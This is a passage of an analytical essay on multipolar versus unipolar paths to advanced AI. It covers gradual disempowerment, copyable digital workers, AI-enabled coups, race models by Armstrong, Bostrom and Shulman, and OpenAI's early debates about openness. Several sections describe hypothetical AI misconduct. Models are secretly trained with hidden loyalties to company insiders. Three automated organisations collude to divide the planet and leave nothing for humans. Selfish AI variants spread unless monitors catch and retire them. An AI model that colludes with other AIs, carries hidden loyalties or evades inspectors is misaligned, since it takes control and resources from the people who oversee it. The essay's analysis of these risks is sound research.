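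Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, objects in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that these pressures would take power from most people but not from everyone. A few dozen people run the leading AI companies and the most powerful states. If their AIs were truthful and did what they wanted, the AIs would tell them that they were about to lose control, and a group that small should be able to agree on a response. He guesses that a future in which all humans lose power, even though developers have solved the technical side of the control problem, is about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. (A misaligned AI is one that pursues goals its designers did not intend.)

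Davidson's objection is strongest when there are few poles. To make the argument he was objecting to as convincing as possible, he imagined about twenty frontier companies, several rival blocs of countries and hundreds of firms adapting AI products. In this scenario, people who handed more control to AI gained an advantage over others, but humanity's total share of control shrank. Careful people used less AI and fell behind. Davidson found this version more convincing than he had expected. The danger that competition will push people out of decisions therefore seems to grow with the number of competitors, although a single world government that lived on AI revenue would need its citizens as little as several such governments would.

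People may also resist. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises gradual scenarios for assuming that feedback always makes things worse and that society slides towards disaster without serious opposition. In his view, conflicts have often changed the course of technology, and fear of advanced AI could set off political movements long before the technology arrives. Kulveit and colleagues do consider protest, but they expect AI-run police and surveillance to make it less effective. Whether resistance succeeds may therefore depend on how early it starts. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), people who depend on AI, or have temporarily delegated decisions to it, count as permanently disempowered only once they have no realistic way to regain their influence.

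### Workers that anyone can copy

Under competition, advanced AI could also affect wages in a way that no earlier machine has. Bostrom described the mechanism in *Superintelligence* (2014), and Hanson imagined a society based on it in *The Age of Em* (2016). Hanson's "ems" are software copies of human brains, but the argument applies to any program that can do a person's job. Anyone with the right hardware can copy a digital expert, without the years it takes to train a human one. If a digital worker costs $1 an hour to run and does work worth $30, employers will profit by adding copies until the extra work is worth only about $1 an hour. A human who does the same job can't then earn more than about $1 an hour.

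Bostrom compares human workers to horses. Carriages and ploughs made horses more useful for a time, but then cars and tractors replaced them, and the US horse population fell from about 26 million in 1915 to 2 million in the early 1950s. If digital workers have feelings, their lives matter too. They might exist in huge numbers with barely enough resources to keep running, and their owners might delete them when a task is done. Hanson, however, expects most ems (emulated human brains) to find their lives worth living. A singleton could keep wages up by limiting the number of copies, but rival powers would find that harder because whoever copied most freely would have the lowest costs.

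Low wages need not make humans poor if they own the hardware, the software and the land. Davidson argues that if AIs earn only what it costs to run them, nearly all the remaining income goes to the people who own capital. Governments could also tax AI earnings and share the money out. Hanson expects humans in his imagined society to live on their investments. People without savings would depend entirely on such taxes or on charity, so this answer still depends on who holds power and whether they use it for everyone.

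It also assumes that AIs, or the people who control them, will go on respecting human property. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, examines this with a model in which humanity and a population of AIs divide the world's resources. For an AI that doesn't care about people at all, a division that benefits both sides compared with life without the other exists only if

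θ < 1 − max(x̄, xₕ).

The AI's independence, θ, is the fraction of its full productivity that it would keep without human help. x̄ is the share of resources needed to sustain human labour and institutions, and xₕ is the share people need to be as well off as they were before AI. For example, if AI makes resources five times as productive in human hands, people need only a fifth of them to live as well as before. If sustaining human labour and institutions takes a tenth, the larger of the two shares is 20%, so a deal that benefits both sides is possible only while the AI would lose more than 20% of its productivity without people.

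If an AI needed no human help, people would have to deter it. In the same example, they would have to be able to destroy more than 20% of what the AI could produce, which gets harder as the AI becomes more capable. If they couldn't, they would need the AI to care about them. Mohseni concludes that mutual dependence can't replace a solution to the control problem. However, Mohseni treats all AIs as one party, so the result leaves out anything humans might gain by playing rival AIs off against each other.

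### Threats and broken promises

Several powerful AIs could also harm people by fighting one another. War destroys things that both sides want, so two rational rivals should usually prefer a settlement that reflects their relative strength. They may fail to reach one because each misjudges the other's strength or bluffs about its own. They may also fail because one side is growing stronger and can't credibly promise to keep to today's terms.

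Suppose two rivals compete for resources worth 100 a year for ten years. The first has a 70% chance of winning everything if it fights now, but only 30% if it waits a year, and a war would cost each side 50. Fighting now is worth 650 to the first rival (70% of 1,000, minus 50). If it waits, the second can give it at most 100 this year. After that, the second needs to offer only enough to prevent a war, which is 220 (30% of the remaining 900, minus 50). Peace is therefore worth at most 320 to the first rival, so it attacks. Both would have done better with a permanent split of 700 and 300, but the second would have had reason to demand more once it became stronger. Where AI capabilities change within months, rivals might often be in this position.

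AIs might be better than governments at keeping promises. If two programs could read each other's code, each could check what the other would do before agreeing. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's model leaves out bargaining, so reliable agreements could make its results much less grim. But the same ability would make threats more credible. Each AI might hurry to commit itself never to back down, hoping to force the other to do so. If both committed before noticing the other's commitment, neither could back down.

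A war could also start by accident. In one of Critch's stories, two countries build systems that watch for attacks and automatically retaliate with all their weapons. One system malfunctions, and the war kills everyone. In another version, people make the final decision, but the faulty system gives them false information and the result is the same. Better detectors would lower the risk, but each country would still rely on a threat to destroy the other. Slower wars would leave more time for someone to negotiate peace.

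A single dominant power would have no rival to fight, which is the best reason to prefer one on safety grounds. But it might have to fight to reach that position, and fear that someone else was about to reach it could provoke a war. Peace among several AIs wouldn't guarantee human safety either, since the AIs could settle their differences in ways that harm humans.

### Preventing a seizure of power

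The strongest argument for having several powers is that a group controlling the only advanced AI could rule without other people's cooperation. Even dictators have always needed people to run the state. Kulveit and colleagues point out that security forces come from the population, and their members can refuse orders or let a government fall. Replacing soldiers, officials and engineers with AI could remove this check on power.

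*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), a study for Forethought, describes three ways a person or small group could use AI to seize power. A head of state could replace officers and civil servants with AIs that obeyed him personally. The head of an AI company, or a few of its engineers, could secretly train its models to be loyal to them, and the army might buy the models without noticing. A small group could also keep the best AI for itself and use it to plan a coup, design weapons and break into computer systems. The study recommends that developers train AIs to refuse to help with coups, that independent experts search models for hidden loyalties, and that no small group have sole use of the most powerful systems.

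Having several developers would make each of these plots harder. If an army bought its AI from three suppliers, one company could not take control of the army through a loyalty hidden in its own systems, and the other two could help look for it. Several suppliers would also make it harder for an AI with dangerous goals of its own to take control, unless they all sold copies of the same model.

However, each new developer is also another group that might attempt a coup. If one successful attempt were enough to take over the world, more developers would increase the danger, just as more holders of a deadly weapon would. The rivals' location also matters. The United States and China could each fall to a small group with AIs loyal to it, and the world would still have two poles. People in either country would have little protection unless that country also had independent developers, courts and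 armed forces.

Even then, rivals abroad would have some value, because they could take in emigrants and eventually overtake the dictatorship. Bostrom fears that nobody could do this under a bad singleton. The argument therefore gives most support to a world in which power is divided both between and within countries, and much less to one in which a few autocrats balance each other.

### Whose values count

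People disagree deeply about what a good future would look like, and whoever ran a unipolar world might impose one vision on everyone. With several powers, more of these visions would have the resources to be pursued. Many people could get most of what they wanted from a modest share of those resources. Somebody who wants a safe home, a long life and a thriving religious community doesn't need the whole galaxy. A compromise among such people might require each of them to give up little, and it would also protect humanity if any one group was badly mistaken about morality.

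A world with several powers does not necessarily give more people a say than a world with one. Six companies with similar founders might represent fewer values than one world government with free elections. Competition might also erode values that take time or resources to uphold. Bostrom argued in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004) that unrestrained competition could gradually eliminate every kind of being that people care about. Beings that devoted all their resources to growth would outcompete those that devoted some to art, play or friendship, and he thought a singleton might be needed to prevent this.

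This argument may exaggerate how much humane values put people at a competitive disadvantage. People who want a wonderful future for their descendants have as much reason to save and invest now as people who only want to own more, and feeding everyone would take a tiny fraction of a vastly larger economy. Competition would then favour patience without eliminating kindness. This reply is persuasive if AIs faithfully pursue their owners' goals and the owners' property is secure. It fails if even a small early disadvantage lets ruthless rivals take over, or if everyone who spends less than the maximum on weapons suffers for it in war.

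### Whether AIs would keep each other in check

Much of the case for several powers depends on rivals noticing and correcting each other's errors. An AI could review another's work, warn people about a suspicious plan or help stop an attack. People may be unable to follow what the most capable systems do, so other AIs could be the only reviewers quick enough to help.

This works only if the AIs have different flaws. Suppose each of three AIs has a 10% chance of a dangerous flaw. If the chances are independent, all three are flawed 0.1% of the time. But if half of that 10% comes from a common source, such as the same training data, all three are flawed about 5% of the time, which is fifty times as often. Distillation and shared open weights can create common flaws. The Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, points out that such failures are hard to notice because when several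 AIs confidently give the same wrong answer, their agreement makes it look right.

Even if the AIs' flaws are independent, there is a 27% chance that at least one of the three is dangerous. Whether three AIs are safer than one therefore depends on the balance between attack and defence. If two sound AIs can contain a dangerous one, the relevant risk is the 0.1% chance that all three have failed. If one dangerous AI can do irreparable harm before the others react, the relevant risk is 27%, and a single AI with a 10% chance of being dangerous would be safer.

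The AIs must also be willing to act against each other for people's benefit. When two are evenly matched, human help could decide which one wins, so both have a reason to offer people good terms. But they might gain more by dividing human resources between themselves. In the fastest version of Critch's production web, three automated organisations cover the Earth with factories. To avoid a conflict, they agree to split the planet and the space above it into three sectors, leaving nothing for humans. People could make such collusion less likely by rewarding AIs that report it, but they would need to verify the reports and still have something valuable to offer.

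Kulveit argues in *Individual AI representatives don’t solve Gradual Disempowerement* (2025) that giving every person a loyal AI would not be enough to make these checks work for the public. At present, somebody who sues a large company can sometimes outwit its lawyers, who are at most as clever as the cleverest humans. But a company with far more computing power than its opponent could have much more capable AIs. Its AIs could also share information and follow one plan, while millions of personal AIs would have to reconcile their owners' conflicting wishes. Kulveit thinks that personal AIs would help somewhat, but that people would also need a state committed to protecting their power.

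Such a state would have to enforce the law consistently. In another part of his model, Mohseni lets different variants of AI compete, and those that keep more resources for themselves spread faster. Well-behaved AIs remain dominant only if somebody reliably penalises the others, such as monitors who catch them, developers who retire them or customers who stop using them. For example, if a selfish variant starts at 1% of all AIs and grows 10% a month while the number of other AIs stays constant, it makes up half the population after about four years. If inspectors remove 5% of the selfish AIs each month, the variant grows by 4.5% a month and still takes over, but later. If they remove 10%, it slowly dies out.

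Hanson has argued that good laws matter more than whether AIs share human values, because AIs that benefit from a legal system have reasons to keep it. But inspectors would probably need advanced AIs of their own to keep up with the ones they inspect. A government with an automated police force would also depend less on its citizens' consent, though courts, elected bodies and several independent suppliers could limit the government's power. Internationally, nobody can compel a great power to obey, so its rivals can only negotiate, withhold trade or make threats.

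## Arguments about how openness changes the race to advanced AI

What AI developers share with one another partly determines how many of them reach advanced AI and how close together. Bostrom examined this question in a 2016 technical report, published in final form in 2017, and found no earlier academic work on it. He used "openness" mostly to mean releasing code promptly and publishing algorithms and ideas. He thought openness could affect the control problem and the political problem by speeding up AI development, making the race closer, and drawing more outsiders into the work.

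### Faster progress

Publishing an existing method lets more people use it at almost no cost. The effect on later research is harder to predict, because companies invest partly in the hope of profiting from ideas their rivals don't have. A law or norm that made everyone share could therefore reduce investment. Bostrom gives several reasons why much of the research would continue anyway. Whoever has an idea first keeps a head start while others learn to copy it. Researchers like to publish, so openness helps with hiring. A company can also give software away to sell something that goes with it, such as technical support. He concludes that one developer choosing to share more would probably speed up AI, while a general rule could speed it up or slow it down. But he also cites an economic model in which even voluntary sharing can drive out so much commercial research that growth slows.

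Faster progress would leave less time to solve the control problem. Openness might speed up safety research too, but Bostrom expects a smaller effect there, because safety researchers are likely to share most of their work anyway. Suppose advanced AI is ten years away and the safety work it needs would take nine. If openness makes general AI research 20% faster and safety research only 5% faster, advanced AI arrives after 8.3 years, before the safety work is finished at 8.6 years.

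Developing advanced AI earlier would also bring its benefits sooner and might prevent disasters from other sources, such as nuclear war or engineered diseases. Bostrom considers all these effects fairly weak because a little more openness would probably change the arrival date only modestly.

### A leader that can't afford to stop

Competition worries him much more. Suppose a developer has built a working AI that needs another six months of safety work, which nobody could have done earlier because it depends on the details of the finished system. A developer with a one-year lead can do the work and still be six months ahead, but one with a three-month lead would end up three months behind, and a less careful rival may launch first. Sharing code and ideas shortens leads, so it can take away the option to pause.

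Openness also adds competitors, and Bostrom expects a large enough group to include at least one team that would go ahead without adequate safeguards. If each rival independently had a 90% chance of waiting, the chance that all of them would wait is 73% with three rivals but only 35% with ten. A larger group would also find it harder to agree on a joint pause.

Some safety measures reduce an AI's performance for as long as they are in use. Bostrom imagines a safe AI that runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one. If the speed of the best AIs doubled every six months, the developer of the safe AI would need a lead of about 40 months to match its rivals' unsafe ones. A measure that only halved the speed would require a lead of six months. Reducing the slowdown can therefore do as much good as giving the leader more time. A leader far enough ahead could use a slow, safe AI as a stopgap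 until it found a better method or persuaded other countries to prevent anyone from launching the unsafe kind.

The argument against openness depends on the leader using its lead to work on safety. A reckless developer with a one-year lead may be no safer than one with a one-month lead. If the leader is reckless and the follower is careful, openness could help by letting the follower catch up. The argument is therefore strongest when the leader is more careful than most of the developers who would learn from it.

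### Whether chips or ideas decide

Openness may also change who wins. When everyone has the same algorithms, computing power matters more, and Bostrom argues that this favours those who are already powerful, because rich companies can buy chips and governments can to some extent control access to them. A secret breakthrough, by contrast, could give a single company or small group an enormous advantage. People might therefore favour openness if they would rather have governments, elites and ordinary citizens control advanced AI in proportion to their current power than have one successful laboratory control it.

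The conclusion can reverse if chips are plentiful and the world is waiting for one last idea. Bostrom illustrates this with a model that he admits is too simple to be realistic. Building an AI takes k key ideas, and each researcher finds any given idea at a rate of r per year. A team of n people who share their discoveries for y years then succeeds with probability

(1 − e⁻ʳⁿʸ)ᵏ.

For example, suppose one researcher has a 9.5% chance of finding any given idea in the time available (ry = 0.1). Here is how a team of ten would then compare with ten people working separately.

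| Ideas still missing | Chance that the team succeeds | Chance that at least one of the ten loners succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 25% | 0.9% |
| 2 | 40% | 8.7% |
| 1 | 63% | 63% |

Bostrom argued that large teams have a huge advantage when projects are closed, because each project has to find every idea itself. If everyone publishes until only one idea is missing, ten people working alone are together as likely to find it as a team of ten. Openness would then make it more likely that a small, unknown group gained control of the future. Bostrom didn't know whether chips or ideas would be the bottleneck, so he was uncertain how openness would affect existing powers overall.

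OpenAI's founders changed their minds about how much computing power advanced AI would need. In February 2016, co-founder Ilya Sutskever told Musk that AI was out of reach because "we lack key ideas" and that large computer clusters mattered less, according to *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*. OpenAI (2024) recounts that by early 2017 the founders had realised AGI would take vast amounts of computing power and billions of dollars a year.

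That suggests chips are the bottleneck, but the need for chips has not always stopped newcomers from gaining power. OpenAI began as a non-profit and was worth $852 billion by May 2026, according to *Federal court rejects Elon Musk's claims against OpenAI* (Ortutay, 2026). Computing power is for sale, so a newcomer can get it by convincing people who already have money to fund it.

### Musk's case for many AIs

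Musk wanted openness as a way to address the political problem. When OpenAI launched in December 2015, he and his co-chair Sam Altman told the journalist Steven Levy that many AIs would probably be better than a few. Levy asked whether they would be helping a "Dr. Evil". Altman answered that most people are good and together keep the bad ones in check, and that many AIs could do the same. He added that if Dr. Evil had the only powerful AI, nothing could counteract it.

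The founders had one rival in mind, Google. That May, Altman had written to Musk that nobody could stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". In February 2016 Musk wrote that Google's AI laboratory DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". In 2023 he gave the same reason for competing through his new company, xAI, telling an audience that nobody should want "a unipolar world where one company dominates in AI", as Fortune (2023) reported.

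Bostrom accepts that openness would make it less likely that a small group monopolised the benefits of AI. He is less convinced that it would help with the control problem. Openness might produce more AIs, but they would be more likely to share a design and therefore the same flaw. Openness would also make a singleton less likely, which he considers a possible disadvantage because a divided world might be unable to contain destructive weapons or protect digital workers.

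Scott Alexander published *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), an influential reply to Musk, within days of OpenAI's launch. He objected that Levy's question assumed someone could control the AI. He described a race between Dr. Good, who tests an AI for as long as safety requires, and Dr. Amoral, who wants to finish first. Dr. Amoral has the easier job and would win a fair race, so the best hope is that the most talented researchers join Dr. Good. But if Dr. Good publishes everything before the tests are complete, Dr. Amoral can download the plans and switch the AI on, so the most careless person in the world decides how fast AI develops.

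Alexander granted that openness made sense if AI improved slowly and was easy to control, since the main question would then be who owned it. But if AI went from the level of a cow to far beyond human level within weeks, he argued, ordinary people would have no time to benefit from having their own AIs. He also thought people exaggerated the danger of monopoly. Microsoft had once seemed unbeatable, but competitors overtook it, and a government would act against any company that began to rival its own power.

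That last point is weak if the government itself wants to abuse AI, or if AI makes a company powerful before officials notice. Alexander recognized the second possibility but replied that a technology that fast and powerful would be a terrible thing to hand to Dr. Evil. He said little about AI that improves over years but remains hard to control, which is closer to what has happened since. In that case, people have time to learn from early failures, so sharing can help with safety. But each release may also leave careful developers with less time.

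### What outsiders can add

Secrecy keeps outside experts from improving both an AI's safety and its capabilities. Openness therefore helps with the control problem only if safety gains more from outside help than capability does. Bostrom gives two reasons why it might. First, developers find out quickly when an AI fails at a task, but may get no such warning that it is dangerous, so they can stay overoptimistic about safety for longer. Outsiders have less reason to share that optimism. Second, safety benefits everyone, including people who don't pay for it, so a company is likely to spend too little on it. Independent researchers and charities may be more willing to work on it.

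A laboratory that cared unusually strongly about safety might lose from this exchange, because outsiders would care less than its own staff. Bostrom warns that most groups probably believe they care unusually strongly, whether or not they do, which makes this a convenient excuse for secrecy.

Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, makes a similar case with the slogan "Safety is error correction." He complains that the best scientists increasingly need permission from a few private companies to work at the frontier, and says medicine, aviation and engineering advanced differently. *Some thoughts on open-source AI* credits open models with much of the progress in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, but predicts that attack will eventually outpace defence.

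The comparison with aviation is only partly reassuring. Investigators can learn from a crash because it doesn't destroy everything, and airlines can then ground similar aircraft, but nobody can recall copies of a model that strangers have downloaded. The value of outside criticism is a strong reason to let independent researchers study a model closely, but a weaker reason to release it to everyone. One advantage of public release over selected access is that the developer can't exclude its harshest critics.

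Openness about capabilities can help outsiders prepare for what is coming. Bostrom points out that it would also show a government when and where to step in, which makes nationalisation more likely. But publishing the science and code would make nationalisation harder, because the work would spread to other countries and leave less for any one government to take over.

### A promise that can be withdrawn

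Rival developers would have less reason to cut corners if they were sure of sharing in the benefits of AI even after losing the race. Openness today might help convince them, because a developer that has always shared its work may find it hard to stop, and a habit of sharing could spread through the field. Bostrom counts this as an advantage for both the control problem and the political problem.

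The most obvious way to make openness safe is for a developer to start open and close later. If advanced AI is still far off, code released now will have spread widely before the final race, so publishing it does little to make that race closer. But Bostrom pointed out that a developer free to close later has made no credible promise to share its work when advanced AI is near. Giving up that freedom makes the promise credible, but the developer may then have to publish something dangerous.

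OpenAI publicly promised openness but kept the option of withholding technology. Altman told Levy that anything the group developed "will be available to everyone". Three weeks earlier, he had written privately to Musk that the organisation's rules would require its board's consent before it released any technology that might endanger humanity. In January 2016 somebody sent Musk a link to Alexander's essay, and Musk forwarded it to his colleagues. Sutskever replied within an hour that it would make sense "to start being less open" as they got closer to building AI. He explained that the "open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". He added that sharing everything was still the right short-term strategy, partly because it helped with recruitment, and Musk answered his message with "Yup".

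Greg Brockman, another founder, was a little franker with the public in an answer he drafted for the magazine *Wired* in March 2016. It said that OpenAI thought it best to give away its research in the short term but might not immediately share a dangerous technology. Musk approved the wording. The emails show that the founders knew the main objection to openness within a month of the launch and planned for it. They also show that outsiders were mistaken to take the early statements as a lasting promise.

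Musk later sued OpenAI for abandoning what he said was a shared commitment to remain a non-profit. OpenAI denied having promised to remain one forever. A federal court dismissed his claims in May 2026 because he had filed them too late, and Musk said he would appeal. The jury did not rule on the merits of his claims (Fortune, 2026), so the case did not settle whether a laboratory's founding statements can bind it. The case was also more about OpenAI's structure than its publications.

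A closed developer can also change course. In February 2025, Altman said that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" about releasing weights (quoted in Willison 2025), and the company released open weights six months later. Bostrom sees a reason to start closed, since it is easier to open up later than to close.

Developers could escape the dilemma by sharing the gains instead of the technology. Bostrom suggests that they own stock in one another, run joint research projects, or appoint a neutral body to monitor progress and settle disputes. A company that owned a tenth of a rival would profit from the rival's success without seeing its code. Sutskever's explanation of "open" also separated sharing the benefits of AI from sharing the science, but it included no way to make OpenAI keep its promise.

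### His verdict on each kind of openness

Because openness has so many parts, Bostrom judged them separately.

| What the developer shares | Judgement | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Science and code | Good in the short term, but probably harmful close to advanced AI if the priority is to avoid extinction | It makes the race closer and pausing harder |
| Safety methods and risk analysis | Good, provided they don't reveal too much else | Outsiders can help, and every developer can use the results |
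| Capabilities and forecasts | Mixed | Society can prepare, but competitors may race harder |
| Goals, values and governance | Generally good | Projects with widely shared goals gain support, and rivals have more reason to trust them |

Krakovna's direct reply, *Clopen AI* (2016), accepted the division between technical and strategic information but called for finer distinctions within technical information. She argued that papers and data were safer to share than code, because other researchers often struggle to reproduce a system from a paper alone. She also proposed publishing the code that defines an AI's objective while keeping secret the code that makes the AI good at pursuing it. The public could then check whether the objective reflected society's values. She wanted the leading companies to agree on joint guidelines, though she recognised that it would be hard to verify what a company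 kept secret.

Today's models have no short piece of code that states all their goals, but some closed developers publish documents describing the goals they intend. Anthropic has a constitution for its Claude models, and OpenAI has a Model Spec. *Transparency and (shifting) priority stacks* says the Model Spec shows more of the developer's intentions and opens them to criticism. Readers can judge whether the stated aims are good, but they can't tell from the documents alone whether the models follow them.

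Whether openness about science and code is desirable also depends on whose interests count. Almost 1% of humanity dies each year. If advanced AI would save everyone alive when it arrived, someone who counts only people alive today could accept about one extra percentage point of risk that it killed everyone in exchange for getting it a year sooner. Someone who gives equal weight to all future generations would reject that trade, because a year's delay takes away very little of a future that could last for millions of years, while the added risk threatens all of it.

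People alive today also have more to gain from a close race because it may spread the benefits. Bostrom reasons that a small share of an astronomically rich civilisation might give a person nearly everything they want, so they should prefer a good chance of a small share to a small chance of an enormous one. For anyone who prioritises preventing human extinction, he judges a closer race harmful on balance for both the control problem and the political problem.

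He later worked out the case for people alive today in more detail. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, assumes that people have 40 years left to live on average, and that a successful superintelligence would raise this to 1,400. If x is the chance that launching it kills everyone, an immediate launch increases life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which means any risk below about 97%. If success added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%. Once he allows safety to improve with time, the best plan is often to move quickly to AGI and then pause briefly before deploying it fully. Haggstrom criticises the paper's "single-minded focus on people alive today", which he finds uncharacteristic of Bostrom. The paper states this limitation itself and leaves future generations for later work.

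The plan depends on being able to pause at the end, and a close race takes away that option. Even someone who cares only about people alive today therefore has a reason to worry about sharing the most advanced methods, although sharing earlier ones could help AI arrive sooner.

### Costly weights and generous followers

Bostrom was writing about methods for building AI and did not consider the release of model weights that are expensive to train. Releasing weights spreads the use of AI much further than publishing a paper does. It does less to spread the ability to lead the race, since training a better model still takes many chips. A company with plenty of chips can get more from released weights by studying the model, distilling it, or using it for AI research.

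Releasing model weights also makes his distinction between safety methods and everything else less clear. Anyone can use a published safety technique, but safety training in an open-weight model is part of the weights, and a user who doesn't want it can remove it with further training.

Alexander, an early critic of open weights, is now neutral about them, partly because training is expensive. In *Open Questions On Open Weights* (2026), he writes that he and other critics had expected AI to consist of algorithms that could leak, which would have let anyone with an open model become a frontier laboratory. He estimates that closed models are about six months ahead of the best open ones, and thinks that if the closed models were safe, their developers could use this time to warn others and prepare defences. He worries more about misuse, but expects governments to respond after the first serious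 harm.

Bostrom's argument about pausing also changes when the leader keeps its methods secret but others release their models openly. In an early example, after OpenAI restricted access to GPT-3, Facebook released an open alternative called OPT-175B, which Giansiracusa contrasted with OpenAI's founding promise. Releases by followers don't reveal the leader's methods, but they limit how long a pause can keep an ability out of general use. If the leader paused for the six months in Bostrom's example, and open models kept improving at the same pace, anyone could download an equally capable AI by the time the safety work was complete.

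Followers learn partly from the leader's products, so the pace might slow if they had less to copy. Secrecy alone would not give the leader six months before it was overtaken, because closed rivals could pass it well before any open model did. Free models from followers might also slow the whole race. If customers switched to them, the leader would earn less from its own model and have less to spend on the next one, much as in the economic model where gifts drive out commercial research.

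This relatively mild picture depends on open models staying behind. Brooks (2025), in *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier*, argues that the most capable models should be open too, because he fears a "digital feudalism" in which people depend on services they can't inspect, adapt or control. Opening these models would give users more independence than older open models do, but it would also remove the six-month gap that Alexander relies on. If the leader published its methods along with its weights, its rivals could start their next models from the same point, creating the close race that Bostrom originally feared.

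## Mathematical models of AI races

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) expresses Bostrom's warning about close races as a small mathematical model. In it, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI, and each is tempted to save time by neglecting safety. Later papers change some of the model's assumptions, and some reach opposite conclusions about openness. These models cannot be used to estimate how likely a disaster is, because nobody has measured the quantities that go into them, but they can show which assumptions a conclusion needs.

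### How much safety a lead can buy

Each team has a fixed capability c and chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The AI works as intended with probability equal to the winning team's s, and otherwise causes a disaster.

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. If a rival succeeds safely, the team gets 1 − e, where e is called "enmity". At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's safe success as bad as a disaster.

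Suppose there are two teams that know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by d. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can let it win and expect (1 − e)s. Alternatively, the follower can cut its own safety to just below s − d, win the race, and expect almost s − d. Undercutting pays when

s − d > (1 − e)s,

which simplifies to s > d/e. The leader can therefore afford safety of at most d/e, or complete safety if d/e is 1 or more. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula for any number of teams, with d as the gap between the top two.

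With e = 0.5, a leader that is 0.3 ahead can maintain safety of 0.6, which leaves a 40% chance of disaster. With a lead of 0.1, it can maintain only 0.2, and the chance of disaster rises to 80%. If the leader kept its safety at 0.6 with the smaller lead, the follower could expect a payoff of 0.3 from letting it win but almost 0.5 from undercutting its safety. Undercutting stops being worthwhile only when the leader reduces its safety to 0.2. The follower therefore raises the risk of disaster even though the leader still wins and the follower never builds an AI.

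This result assumes that there is one winner, that a single choice settles the race, and that safety always slows a team down. The last assumption matters a great deal. If each unit of safety lowered a team's score by only a third of a unit, the follower would have to cut three times as much safety to overtake, and a lead of 0.1 would allow safety of 0.6. If precautions did not slow teams at all, any lead would allow complete safety. Armstrong and colleagues therefore suggest favouring kinds of AI research in which a team gains little by taking risks.

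### Sharing technology or sharing the gains

Openness about methods reduces the lead, d. If enmity, e, is a half and openness cuts the lead from 0.3 to 0.1, the leader's safety falls from 0.6 to 0.2. But openness might also reduce enmity. Armstrong and colleagues list "sharing technologies or discoveries" among the ways to build trust between rivals, without considering that it would also shrink the lead. Because safety depends on d/e, sharing makes the race safer only if it reduces enmity by a larger proportion than it reduces the lead. In this example, enmity would have to fall from a half to one sixth to restore safety to 0.6.

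Sharing the gains lowers enmity without changing the lead. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) applies the model to this idea. In the example with a lead of 0.1, the winner could reduce enmity to 1/6 by promising the loser about 18% of its prize. The promise raises the leader's expected payoff from 0.20 to 0.49, because a 20% chance of a prize worth 1 becomes a 60% chance of keeping 0.82. The follower's expected payoff rises from 0.10 to 0.41.

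The calculation assumes that the loser believes the promise and that a payment can make up for losing. A company might accept a share of profits, but a government that fears a rival's army probably would not.

*The IAEA Solution* models a pact in which a laggard agrees not to pursue one dangerous kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in exchange. Such a pact can sometimes hold without outside enforcement. When it does, sharing prevents a race, but the leader has to choose carefully what it shares and make sharing conditional on the laggard's restraint.

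### What rivals know about each other

Developers can also be open about how capable they are without revealing their methods. Armstrong and colleagues compared situations in which teams know nobody's capability (not even their own), only their own, or everyone's. In each, they looked for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices where no team would gain by changing only its own choice.

Each team's capability is a random value between 0 and µ. Cutting corners can easily decide the race when µ is small, but capability matters more when µ is large. With e = 0.5, the model's formulas give these chances of disaster.

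| What each team knows | Two teams, µ = 1 | Five teams, µ = 1 | Two teams, µ = 5 | Five teams, µ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own | 56% | 72% | 3.0% | 1.3% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 9.7% | 22% |

The risk is always lowest when teams know nothing about their own or each other's capabilities. Armstrong and colleagues thought such ignorance was close to reality in 2013, since researchers knew what resources they had but not how hard it was to build AI. That assumption is less realistic now that testing firms publish comparable scores for the leading models.

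More teams usually mean more danger, but five teams are safer than two when µ is 5 and teams know only their own capability. Under those conditions, weak teams take the risks, so the winner is reckless only if every team is weak, which is less likely with five teams. When everyone's capability is public, the leader takes risks if the runner-up is close behind, which is more likely in a larger field. This also explains why secrecy is safer than public knowledge when µ is 5. When µ is 1, public knowledge is safer, so the model doesn't support a general rule in favour of secrecy.

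In this model the higher score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck to a race between two states. A state's chance of winning is

1 / (1 + exp(−m × its lead in score)),

where m is how decisive the race is. A score lead of 0.1 gives a 55% chance of winning if m is 2, and 88% if m is 20. More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because the same cut in safety buys a larger improvement in the odds. In one case they simulated, public knowledge was safer than secrecy when m was below about 6, and secrecy was safer above that.

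Secrecy can be dangerous because a state may wrongly believe it is behind. Emery-Xu and colleagues give the example of Soviet boasts about missiles in the 1950s, which helped provoke a rapid American build-up. By 1961 the United States had 40 intercontinental missiles to the Soviet Union's 4.

They expect races to become more decisive as a technology matures and luck plays a smaller part. This would favour openness about capabilities early on and secrecy near the end. Bostrom reaches a similar conclusion about openness in science and code, but for a different reason.

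Emery-Xu and colleagues also considered a race in which even the loser's tests can cause a disaster. Both sides then take less care, because each gets only part of the benefit of its own precautions. That version is closer to a multipolar world and more dangerous than the version with a single winner.

A larger lead may not always make a race safer. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a model of rival states, a wider gap lowers the risk when hostility is low but raises it when hostility is high, according to Emery-Xu and colleagues' summary. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), human players who fell behind were more inclined to choose unsafe development. Players also responded to their opponent's earlier actions. A simplified game is weak evidence about how companies would behave, but the results are a reason to doubt that developers who fall behind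 will give up.

### When regulation helps

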